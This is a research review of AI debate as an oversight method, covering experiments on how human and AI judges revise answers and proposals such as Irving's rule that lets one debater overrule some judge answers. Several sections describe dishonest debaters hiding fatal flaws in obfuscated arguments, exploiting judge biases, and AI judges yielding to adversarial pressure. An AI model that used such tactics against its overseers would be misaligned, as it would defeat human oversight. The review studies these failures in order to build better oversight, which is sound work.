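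Judges sometimes switch to a wrong answer without being persuaded to. In 135 of the consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant agreed with it, yet judges switched to the wrong answer in 14 of these (10 percent). That is close to the rates after debate, so some of the harmful changes in the debate rows may come from judges who were wavering anyway.

The benefit was clearest among people with mainstream views, who gave up 13 percent of their right answers after debate and 36 percent after consultancy. For sceptics the figures were 17 and 25 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

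Confident mistakes were the hardest to correct. After a debate, judges corrected 61.5 percent of wrong answers held with low confidence (40 or less out of 100), but only a third of those held with high confidence (70 or more). This matters for systematic errors because a judge who misunderstands kidney function, for example, may feel quite sure about it. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident judges, but the difference was only about four points and not statistically significant.

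### Asking about something the debate did not cover

In another condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one subtopic changes what people believe about a related one. For example, a judge might read the debate about American policy in the 1970s and then answer whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight and disrupted the market, or involved a test flight and showed that such aircraft were not feasible. The 89 people in this condition scored 50.6 percent on the first subtopic before the debate and 58.4 percent on the related one afterwards.

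The researchers conclude that the benefit of debate appears to transfer, but the evidence for this is weak. If 89 people answered by tossing coins, their score would be at least as far from 50 percent as the observed score about 14 percent of the time. Adjusted for the number of tests in the study, the p-value is 1.0. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 49 to 67 percent.

The researchers also point out that 58.4 percent is almost the same as the 57.6 percent scored by people who answered again on the subtopic they had read about. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the study could have missed a substantial difference.

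Comparing the scores before and after the debate doesn't help much either, because the second question could have been easier. The study needed a group that answered the related question without reading a debate. The nearest substitute is the average score before any debate across all the experiments with people, 48.5 percent. The score after the debate is ten points higher, which suggests transfer but does not establish it.

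Even a clear gain might not mean that people had changed their wider view. The debaters had to argue from their general position, so in the debate about American policy they mentioned that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who remembered that fact could work out the likely answer about the accident without reconsidering anything else.

The test also does not show whether a judge's answers contradict each other, because nobody asked these judges about the first subtopic again after the debate. A judge might now say the accident involved a commercial flight, yet still believe there was no supersonic market in the 1970s for the United States to restrict.

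The study recorded some contradictions, but they came before the debate. Only 67.3 percent of people gave a specific answer that matched their general belief, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The published figures imply that 67 of the 223 people with the wrong general belief chose a specific statement written to go with the right one. Some of these pairs plainly conflict, such as believing both that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft and that a ban on supersonic passenger flights constrained an existing market. Other pairs are compatible, since someone who thinks no quantum computer works yet can still accept a forecast of thousands by 2030.

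Carro and colleagues used the 67.3 percent figure to check that their general and specific statements were related, and did not tell anyone when their answers did not match. Still, the figure suggests contradictions could be common even when a person answers two related questions in the same sitting.

### Voting and discussion

To study voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their judges into 72 groups of three after the experiments. The members of each group had read the same debate and answered separately. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

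Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any method tried with people, but it was right in only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority vote. Most of the improvement came from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right 58.6 percent of the time after reading a debate, so voting added between four and seven points. That is roughly the expected gain, since a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8 percent of the time.

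In one of those three experiments, 127 people read a debate, answered alone, and then talked to each other in a chat room with a neutral coordinator, who closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Six people corrected a wrong answer and seven gave up a right one, so accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another of the three, 105 people each exchanged arguments with two AI judges on opposite sides. Nine people corrected a wrong answer and six gave up a right one, and confidence again rose by five points.

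A jury that reviews a contradiction should record its votes before any discussion, because discussion may make the jurors more confident without making them more accurate.

AI judges on panels tended strongly to move towards the majority's answer. Carro and colleagues formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. During discussion, 25.1 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 percent.

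This pull can do harm because correct judges also give way. In the three-judge panels, judges with a correct minority view gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for judges with a wrong one, though the difference is not statistically significant. Forced agreement clearly reduced accuracy in panels where most judges held the right general belief, from 92.6 to 81.9 percent.

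Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better. Only 11.1 percent of judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer, compared with 27.8 percent of those in a wrong minority. The researchers had also given these judges different personas, so the variety of models may not fully explain the result. They told every judge to keep to its assigned belief but revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so some apparent changes of mind may reflect how each model weighed those two instructions.

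Treating AI judges as substitutes for people in this kind of research would be risky. Without any assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent accuracy after reading debates, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 percent. The small model Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3 percent of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4 percent when it came second. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the background and beliefs of particular participants, but after a debate the AI judge and the participant reached the same verdict only 66.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

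### More time and more pressure

Giving a judge more time is the simplest way to settle a contradiction, but it may not help if the judge has already seen an AI's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants estimated the probability of each answer three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, and the participants knew only that it was usually but not always right.

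Research helped on average, roughly doubling the odds that people gave to the correct answer. But when GPT-4 was wrong, research also made people more confident in its wrong answer, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This tendency to favour what one already believes is called confirmation bias.

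The participants answered correctly about 74 percent of the time, no better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. Half of them also received research questions written by GPT-4, which made no overall difference to their accuracy. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

Everyone in this experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing their research, so something other than that answer may have caused some of the rise in confidence. A hard legal question can mislead a novice even without seeing the AI's answer. The main experiment also had no debate, in which an opponent could have pointed to the missing evidence. Even so, it would be sensible to let judges research a flagged question before they learn which answer a debater or an auditor prefers.

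*Jagged Judges* tested how nine AI models respond when someone directly challenges their verdicts. The models changed 2 to 9 percent of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added meaningless text or swapped the order of two arguments. They changed 25 to 71 percent when they faced scripted objections over ten turns, and 62 to 91 percent when another AI adapted its arguments to their replies.

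A judge can give steady answers to a repeated question and still yield to pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest model under repetition and reordering, changing only 2 percent of its verdicts, but it changed 44 percent under sustained pressure. The most effective first challenge was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. If people react the same way, telling a judge that other jurors disagree could make the judge abandon a correct answer.

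Most of the changes moved away from the right answer, as the previous section mentioned, but this does not necessarily mean that pressure works better on right answers than on wrong ones. On a yes/no question, any change to a right verdict makes it wrong, so if a judge was right 60 percent of the time and changed verdicts at random, 60 percent of the changes would be harmful.

By the same reasoning, if judges in the COVID-19 study had switched at random, about 63 percent of their changes after debate would have been harmful. In fact, 43 of the 117 changes (37 percent) were harmful. People in that study tended to switch toward the correct answer, whereas most of the pressure on the AI judges seems to have given them little information about which answer was right.

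*Jagged Judges* used deliberately difficult cases and did not test people. On one sample not selected for difficulty, scripted pressure changed a share of verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points lower than on the difficult cases, while the adaptive AI changed about the same share as it had on those cases.

In the same study, the best predictor of which verdicts would change was disagreement among the nine models before any pressure, with an average correlation of 0.59. Changes when the same model answered again were a weaker predictor (0.42), as were changes when the order was swapped (0.37). If the same holds for people, an auditor looking for fragile answers might learn more by asking several judges once than by asking one judge several times.

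### Confidence as a debate goes on

A judge who reports confidence throughout a debate leaves a record of when their opinion changed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, from 2023, human debaters had read a short story and the judge had not. The judge gave a probability for each answer at the start and after every round, could question the debaters and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

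log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 80 to 83 percent earns just enough to pay for one more round.

Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. They almost always started with close to 50 percent confidence in each answer, so the experiment shows how people form an opinion but gives little evidence about how they give one up. The published results don't include how often judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one, or the reverse, during a debate.

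The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round whenever a judge changes sides, to prevent the mistakes made by judges who switched and then stopped immediately.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran similar tests with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript, even though they could ask about whatever was still unclear. The researchers compared final answers between conditions and did not ask the same judge before and after a debate. We therefore know the net gain of 28 points over no help, but not how often debate led judges to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

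Low confidence could help an auditor decide which answers to review, but the right threshold depends on the questions. When Khan and colleagues (2024) kept only judgements made with at least 75 percent confidence, 94 percent of them were right. With the same threshold, Carro and colleagues found that only 74 percent were right. Judges in the 2024 study may have had better grounds for confidence because debaters could quote the story and a program checked the quotations. An auditor should therefore set the threshold using questions on the same subject whose answers are already known.

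A rise in confidence is not evidence that an answer has improved. In the October 2026 study, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 after consultancy, although accuracy did not improve. Debate did improve accuracy, but confidence rose less, from 58.2 to 67.9.

### An experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments showed judges two of their own conflicting answers and asked which they would give up. None compared a rule that allows revisions with one that forbids them, or checked whether judges who corrected one answer then changed the others that depended on it.

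The general and specific questions from the October 2026 study would suit such an experiment. Whenever a person's two answers don't match, exactly one is wrong, because each topic pairs a true general statement with true specific ones and a false general statement with false ones. Experimenters would first have to remove the pairs that don't strictly conflict, such as the one about quantum computers. They could then randomly split people with mismatched answers into two groups. One group would see both answers side by side and could change either. The other would answer both questions again without being told about the mismatch, which would show how many changes come from simply being asked twice.

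If 35 percent of people correct their wrong answer when simply asked again, and 50 percent do so when shown the conflict, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Since only about a third of people gave mismatched answers, the experimenters would have to recruit roughly a thousand people, and more after excluding pairs of answers that are actually compatible. They would need to count right answers as well as matching ones, because a person can also remove the conflict by giving up the right answer.

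## Letting a debater overrule some of the judge's answers

Flags and revisions deal only with errors that somebody notices. A judge who always misunderstands kidney function in the same way may never give two answers that conflict. To guard against such hidden errors, Geoffrey Irving proposed letting Bob overrule a limited share of the judge's answers, in the May 2025 UK AISI post that defines the human oracle. If Alice's argument still stands, it did not depend on a similar number of errors by the judge.

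The proposal targets systematic errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe, says random errors should average out over training. It identifies claims that play on people's biases or emotions as the main concern, and suggests letting debaters block the types of claim that people tend to misjudge. In a later comment, Irving applies this concern to AI safety itself, saying that many organisations plan to supervise automated safety research with methods like debate, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

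### A limit on errors in unknown places

Theorists usually treat debate as a shortcut for a much longer computation in which a human would answer every leaf question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate define correctness by the human's judgements. But if people are systematically biased, the full computation can give a wrong result, and a perfect shortcut will reproduce it.

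Irving therefore makes a weaker assumption, which is that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. In symbols,

Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ,

where H is the human oracle and μ is a distribution that gives the frequency of each question. Irving leaves errors in known places to other methods, and a judge's revisions could be one of them.

The protocol adds one move to the debate. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions as ones on which the judge is not to be trusted, subject to two conditions:

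- If the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
- The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, measured on the same distribution μ.

Suppose Alice's claim is false, and only the judge's errors make it look true. By assumption, the judge errs on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob can mark exactly those questions and replace each wrong answer with the right one. Every answer in the debate is then correct, so Alice loses.

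If Alice's claim is true, Bob can still replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice wins if her argument holds under every set of changes he is allowed to make. If she has no such argument, some allowed set of changes defeats her, and Bob will find it if he has unlimited computing power. So when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds despite any errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

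Bob chooses his rule before the arguments begin, so Alice might switch to an argument that the rule doesn't affect. This is consistent with the result if a combination of arguments counts as an argument. If Bob can defeat either of two arguments but no single rule defeats both, the two together make one robust argument, because the claim follows if either of them holds.

In the dosing case, Alice might support the sub-claim about side effects with the trial's own records, a hospital registry and an insurer's data, any two of which would be enough to establish it. Suppose the judge accepts all three. The sub-claim still stands if Bob's allowance lets him overrule only one of those answers, but he can defeat it by overruling two, even if the judge was right about all three.

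A defeat for Alice therefore does not show that her claim is false. The organisers could follow it with a second debate in which she defends the opposite claim. If she loses that one too, neither side has an argument robust enough to rely on, and the protocol should leave the question open. Irving's post does not include this second debate, but it follows naturally from giving Bob a power that Alice lacks.

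### Which questions to measure errors on

A judge's error rate depends on which questions the judge is asked. Irving contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the induced distribution, the leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. The two can be very different.

Suppose there are a million ordinary questions, all equally common, and the judge gets 1 percent of them, or 10,000, wrong. Debaters rewarded for winning could learn which questions those are. If they asked the judge 500 leaf questions, all 500 could come from those 10,000, and the judge would get every one wrong despite being right about 99 percent of ordinary questions.

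Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem when AI agents do alignment research, because optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

The choice of distribution also determines how many answers Bob can rewrite. If his allowance is 1 percent of the 500 leaf questions, he can rewrite only five answers, which leaves 495 errors in place. If it is 1 percent of the million ordinary questions, he can rewrite 10,000 answers, more than enough to cover all 500. An honest Bob could then correct every error, but if the 500 answers were correct, a dishonest Bob could overturn them all and defeat any argument that depends on them.

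Developers can find the induced distribution by recording the questions that the trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. In both cases ε remains an assumption, because developers can know which questions are asked without knowing how many the judge gets wrong. The induced distribution can also shift when the rules change. With a larger allowance for Bob, some arguments that used to win now lose, so the debaters learn to ask other questions, and an error rate measured earlier may no longer apply.

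Another option is to return no verdict when the leaf questions differ too much from those that people are known to answer reliably. This avoids trusting the judge on unfamiliar questions, but it also makes debate useless for new kinds of question, which may be the ones people most need help with.

### Cliff, the saved copy of Bob

Bob's rule has to give a yes or no answer to every possible question, so the full list of answers is far too long for Bob to write down or read out at the start of a debate. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 300 bits, even though 300 bits hold fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text.

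Irving's solution borrows the saved copy from cross-examination, but this time the copy is of Bob:

1. The debate starts with a question, such as whether the dosing rule is safe for patients over 65.
2. The system saves a copy of Bob at that point. Irving calls the copy Cliff. To find out whether the rule marks a particular question, the system asks Cliff whether to reject it.
3. The system draws random questions from μ and asks Cliff about each one, to check that he does not reject too many.
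4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever the debate puts a question to the judge that Cliff rejects, Bob can set the answer.

The system resets Cliff to his saved state after every question. Without the reset, he could reject few questions during the check and many during the debate. He could also wait to see which answers Alice needed before deciding which to reject. With the reset, each decision depends only on the current question, so the check measures the rejection rate of the same rule he uses in the debate. If the model's replies are partly random, the system would also have to keep the random element the same each time, or Cliff could reject a question once and accept it the next time.

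Resetting Cliff also keeps the rejections consistent. A question about kidney function might come up under the sub-claim about side effects and again under the one about resemblance. Cliff makes the same decision both times, so Bob cannot reject the judge's answer only where it hurts him. Both debaters continue from the point where the system saved Cliff, so Irving expects them to know what Cliff will do. Alice can then avoid arguments that Cliff would defeat.

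However, Irving's rules do not require Bob to give the same replacement each time. He could change the answer to yes under one sub-claim and to no under the other, which would create a contradiction the judge never made. Asking Cliff for the replacement as well as the decision would prevent this. It would not help with paraphrases, since Cliff might reject one wording of a question and accept another.

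The sampling check needs no human time, because only Cliff has to answer. With a limit of 1 percent and a sample of 1,000 questions, Cliff would reject about ten if his overall rejection rate were exactly at the limit. If the organisers allow up to 15 rejections, he would fail the check about 5 percent of the time at that rate. He would pass only about 0.2 percent of the time if his rate were 3 percent, but more often than not if it were 1.5 percent. The organisers could draw a larger sample if such a small excess mattered.

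However, a sample of ordinary questions would rarely include any about the dosing rule, so Cliff could reject every question about it and still pass easily. This would be within the rules, because his allowance is a share of all ordinary questions, but the claim would then be impossible to defend.

### What Cliff has to work out in advance

Irving warns that Cliff may have to think through a great deal before the debate starts, which could be very hard. The dosing debate has 10,000 possible leaf questions, and the system saves Bob before he has seen how Alice will divide the claim. Cliff still has to recognise the questions that the judge would get wrong, starting afresh each time.

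It might be possible to build up Cliff's rule gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but Irving does not know how. Bob could not just give each of ten branches a tenth of his allowance, because different branches can lead to the same question. Suppose Bob accepts the judge's answer about kidney function in the branch on side effects, then finds in the branch on resemblance that he needs to reject it. Letting him change the decision would make his rejections inconsistent, but forbidding it would hold him to a choice he made before he knew why it mattered.

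The result about robust arguments assumes that Bob can choose any set of questions within his allowance, but a real model has limited computing power and can use only sets that it can describe efficiently. It can describe "every question that depends on kidney function" this way, but probably not a thousand unrelated slips. Irving's intuition in the post is that something meaningful would still hold for limited debaters, but he expresses no confidence in this.

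There is some reason for that hope. Errors with no pattern are hard for Bob to describe and for an equally limited Alice to seek out, while a pattern makes errors easier for her to exploit and for him to mark. But Alice may still find an error that Bob could not describe, because she needs only one useful error and can look for it during the debate, after Cliff's rule is fixed.

### Whether anyone can measure ε

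In the comments on UK AISI's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about philosophy and AI safety, asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be verifiable by experiment. But for many questions a debate would put to a person, there are no known correct answers to check theirs against.

One of Irving's two replies was that the slower expert teams discussed earlier can, in some cases, help developers estimate ε, provided they also know μ, which is hard to know. For example, if a team reviewed 300 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, the developers could say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below about 1 percent. To lower that bound to 0.1 percent, the team would need to review about 3,000 answers and again find no errors. These figures assume that the team is right. If it shares the judge's misunderstanding,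 it will count the judge's errors as correct answers.

Irving's other reply was to choose ε based on competitiveness rather than safety. Developers would raise ε until the debates stopped being useful for some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing", but expects the same approach to come up for many safety settings that reduce capability somewhat.

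That procedure shows how many errors the protocol can guard against while debates stay useful, but not how many the judge makes. Suppose debates about safety research remain useful until ε reaches 3 percent, so the developers set it at 2 percent. If the judge is systematically wrong on 5 percent of the questions, the guarantee fails, and the procedure does not reveal this. The setting still protects against more errors than an ordinary debate, but it cannot support a claim that the system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists the same gap among its open challenges, since nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough.

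Consistency checks offer a partial answer that neither Dai nor Irving mentions. They can show that a value of ε is too small, but not that it is large enough. In the earlier example, 12 contradictory triples out of 100 implied an error rate of at least 4 percent in those answers, and allowing for chance in the sample lowers that minimum to about 2 percent. Setting ε to 1 percent would then be too low if the triples were typical of the questions on which the developers measure ε, and if the auditor had repeated the triples to average out noise.

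Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that human error needs a much richer theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, and others push the answer in a predictable direction. Cliff's rule depends only on the question, so it cannot identify the answers a judge gave while tired. It could detect manipulation only if Cliff saw everything the judge had read along with the question.

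### Rejecting only the answers that matter

Dai's other objection is to the power the protocol gives Bob. In Dai's analogy, the judge is an oracle that correctly says whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and Bob may reject the oracle's answers for a fraction ε of all programs. The programs relevant to this one are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can reject every answer that bears on it. Alice then cannot win unless she can prove the result herself, even though the oracle would have answered correctly.

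Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was and asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question under debate. Irving replied only about how to set ε. The protocol with Cliff does follow that order, because the system saves the copy after the debate's question is known.

The objection also applies to the dosing rule. With an allowance of 1 percent of a million ordinary questions, Bob can reject 10,000 answers, enough to cover every possible leaf question about the rule. Basing the allowance on the questions that debaters actually ask may not help. If the 500 leaf questions came from debates on 100 topics, with five questions each, Bob's five rejections would cover one entire topic.

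Bob loses this advantage only if ε applies to each topic separately. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do something close to this in a protocol with one AI system and no opponent. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a fraction ε of the answers to its own questions change, and they require this for every input. Counting the same way in the dosing debate would let Bob reject 100 of the 10,000 possible leaf questions.

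| What ε is a fraction of | Bob's allowance at 1 percent | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A million ordinary questions | 10,000, enough for every leaf question about the dosing rule | At most 10,000 errors, on any topics |
| 500 leaf questions from 100 topics | 5, enough for every question from one topic | At most 5 errors among the 500 |
| 10,000 possible leaf questions about the dosing rule | 100 | At most 100 errors about this rule |

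The narrower allowance requires a much stronger assumption. If 500 of the 10,000 leaf questions about the dosing rule depend on kidney function, a judge who misunderstands it could get all 500 wrong. That is well within 1 percent of a million ordinary questions, but five times the limit for this topic. Measuring ε topic by topic therefore makes the contest fair but relies on an assumption that may well be false. If developers measure ε across all topics instead, the assumption is believable, but nobody can beat the opponent.

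No choice of ε fully resolves this, but the problem is smaller for arguments with many separate lines of support. A claim supported this way may survive 100 rejections, whereas Bob can defeat a claim that depends on a single leaf question by rejecting that question. Dai asked what kinds of question have arguments with many lines of support, and Irving's reply did not address that either.

### Later work

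In the post, Irving mentioned upcoming work on debaters with limited computing power and hoped to see whether the two approaches could be combined. A month later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) published a protocol for such debaters in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In it, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true, but he cannot overrule the judge. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, asks whether a version of that protocol could let Bob block questions that exploit systematic human bias, and cites Irving's post as the starting point.

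Nobody appears to have published a full proof for the version with Cliff yet, or tested it in an experiment, with either human or AI judges. In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave Bob the right to object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, but their proofs treat the judge's answers as correct.

### How rejection differs from revision

Bob rewrites one of the judge's answers to test whether Alice's argument depends on it. Nobody, including Bob, has to believe the new answer, whereas a judge who revises an answer has changed their mind. The system should therefore keep Bob's replacements out of the record of the judge's answers and out of the training data for any model that learns to predict the judge. Otherwise the system would learn about human judgement partly from a hostile debater's answers.

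Rejection can guard against errors that the judge makes with perfect consistency, because it does not depend on anyone finding a contradiction. Bob gains nothing by repeatedly trying to reopen a lost point, because Cliff's rule is fixed before the arguments start.

Bob's power to reject answers protects only against mistakes that favour Alice. If the judge wrongly sides with Bob about frailty, Bob has no reason to reject that answer, and Alice cannot. Revising the answer could restore her claim. Rejection alone therefore suits decisions where acting on a false claim would do more harm than failing to act on a true one, such as whether to adopt a new drug dose when the old one works reasonably well.

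The two methods can be combined, with revision correcting the errors that someone finds and rejection guarding against the rest. If reviews of flagged answers cut the judge's error rate on the dosing questions from 3 percent to 1 percent, Bob's allowance could fall from 300 leaf questions to 100. Alice could then win with true claims that would not have survived 300 changes. Before lowering the allowance, the developers would need an expert team to confirm the lower error rate on a random sample of the remaining answers.

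## Requiring arguments that survive a few wrong answers

Letting Bob overrule the judge tests whether Alice's argument can withstand errors, but it can also give him enough power to defeat any claim. Another defence requires Alice to present stable arguments, whose conclusions hold even if a few of their sub-claims are false. An unflagged wrong answer or an unresolved contradiction should then rarely decide the outcome. Theorists arrived at this idea while studying flaws that the debaters themselves can't find.

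### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that in OpenAI's debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but does not reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and splits her claim into two, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one of these is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again, and after enough guesses he will almost certainly be disputing a true statement.

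Barnes and Christiano also describe a method for the dishonest debater that needs no cryptography. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and supports their answer, then defend the sub-claim in the same way, using a further sub-claim. After many repetitions, they have a collection of plausible claims to build on, some of them false, without knowing which.

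The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. One honest argument about a physics problem had about 30 steps, with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent steps are each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 74 percent. If each step is 96 percent likely to be right, a difference few judges could detect, that chance falls to 29 percent.

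Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only two kinds of argument: those small enough to search for a single flaw, and those robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. Later protocols try to define the second kind precisely.

### A limit on sensitivity in doubly-efficient debate

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol, Alice must write out her whole argument and state how likely a human is to give each answer. Bob can then repeat the work and find the step where she went wrong. Small errors can still add up, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit how strongly the result can depend on the judge's answers.

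Let M be a set of instructions that reaches a yes or no by putting questions to the human oracle H, and let H′ be any other oracle, with slightly different answers. M is K-Lipschitz at H if, for every input,

|P(M says yes using H) − P(M says yes using H′)| < K × the largest value of |P(H(z) = yes) − P(H′(z) = yes)| over all questions z.

If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final yes changes by less than about K points.

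Recording errors have a limited effect on averages. If 100 people answer a yes/no question and each answer has a 1 percent chance of being recorded wrongly, the expected share of yes answers changes by at most one percentage point. But if the task is to determine whether the number of yes answers is odd, a single error reverses the result, and the same error rate makes it wrong 43 percent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic.

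The number of human answers the protocol needs grows with the square of K. The earlier figure of 20 million answers to a disputed question was for K = 1, and K = 10 would require 2 billion. Alice also has a heavy burden of writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare her task to documenting every piece of a program so fully that any plausible criticism is already answered.

### Stability in prover-estimator debate

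The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, lets Alice go back to expanding only one branch of her argument. It no longer expects Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That sub-claim becomes the next claim.
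4. The scoring compares Bob's estimates for the sub-claims with his earlier estimate for the claim they support. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and Bob loses them. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points.
5. At the end, the judge answers the leaf question, and the scoring compares that answer with Bob's estimate.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among ten, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate for it will be off by only 10 points and she will gain little. If she hides the flaw among ten sub-claims again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point.

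If Alice is honest and Bob underestimates her claim, his estimates must eventually conflict with each other or with the judge's answer. The stakes rise each round so that what Alice gains from that conflict outweighs her earlier losses. With a tolerance of 10 points for errors in Bob's estimates, the paper's formula makes each round worth 80 times as much as the one before.

Bob still has a way to cheat. Suppose Alice's claim is true and requires all ten of its sub-claims to be true. Bob can give each a 90 percent chance, treat them as independent, and give the whole claim 35 percent. His estimates are consistent, and he is 65 points wrong about the claim while being only 10 points wrong about any sub-claim. Stability rules out arguments that allow this. In the version used for the main theorem, an argument is stable with tolerance δ if

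|P(claim accepted, using p) − P(claim accepted, using p′)| < δ/2

whenever the two sets of probabilities, p and p′, differ by less than δ for every sub-claim. Here p gives every sub-claim its correct answer, and each probability may depend on the answers to earlier sub-claims.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example of an argument where someone who believes each sub-claim with 90 percent probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95 percent. With three independent sub-claims at 90 percent each, the main claim has a probability of 97 percent if it requires only two of them to be true, but 73 percent if it requires all three.

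Alice needs a stable argument to win with a true claim. Bob can stop her from profiting from a false one even if her argument is unstable, so the authors describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. Barnes, commenting on the post, praised the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the original examples, because it excludes conjunctive arguments, where every step has to be right, and some honest arguments have that form. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as telling those honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting both.

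### Where stable arguments come from

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making an argument stable by replacing each question to the judge with several questions about independent pieces of evidence and taking the majority answer. This helps only if the judge's errors on those questions are largely independent. For example, the majority answer to nine questions that all depend on the judge's understanding of kidney function may be no more reliable than the answer to one.

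The protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish this another way. This weakens the claim that stability matters only for usefulness. When Alice's argument relies on a majority vote, safety depends on independence, because a shared error can make the vote support a false claim. The paper leaves open how a human judge could tell whether their uncertainties about two pieces of evidence are correlated.

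Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, described how Alice could exploit a judge's contradictions. Suppose the judge tends to accept claims that sound positive. Alice can use this bias to word her sub-claims so that the judge's answers to them are inconsistent. Bob can either predict those answers, which makes his own estimates inconsistent, or keep his estimates consistent and disagree with the judge. Alice can win points from him either way. Irving replied that systematic human bias is a big issue.

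The guarantees have other limits. They hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong debater on a particular one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the paper's bound on his computing effort quadruples with each added sub-claim, so ten sub-claims multiply it by about a million. Irving also says that Bob must know what Alice knows. If she is a much stronger model, she may find arguments he can't defend against.

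### Letting Bob reject a fragile argument

The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues removes several of these limits. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Everyone has agreed in advance on a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote. If her answers do not give her claim under that rule, she loses.
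3. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in her answers. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to it, and they repeat the process.
5. At a leaf question, the judge answers. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

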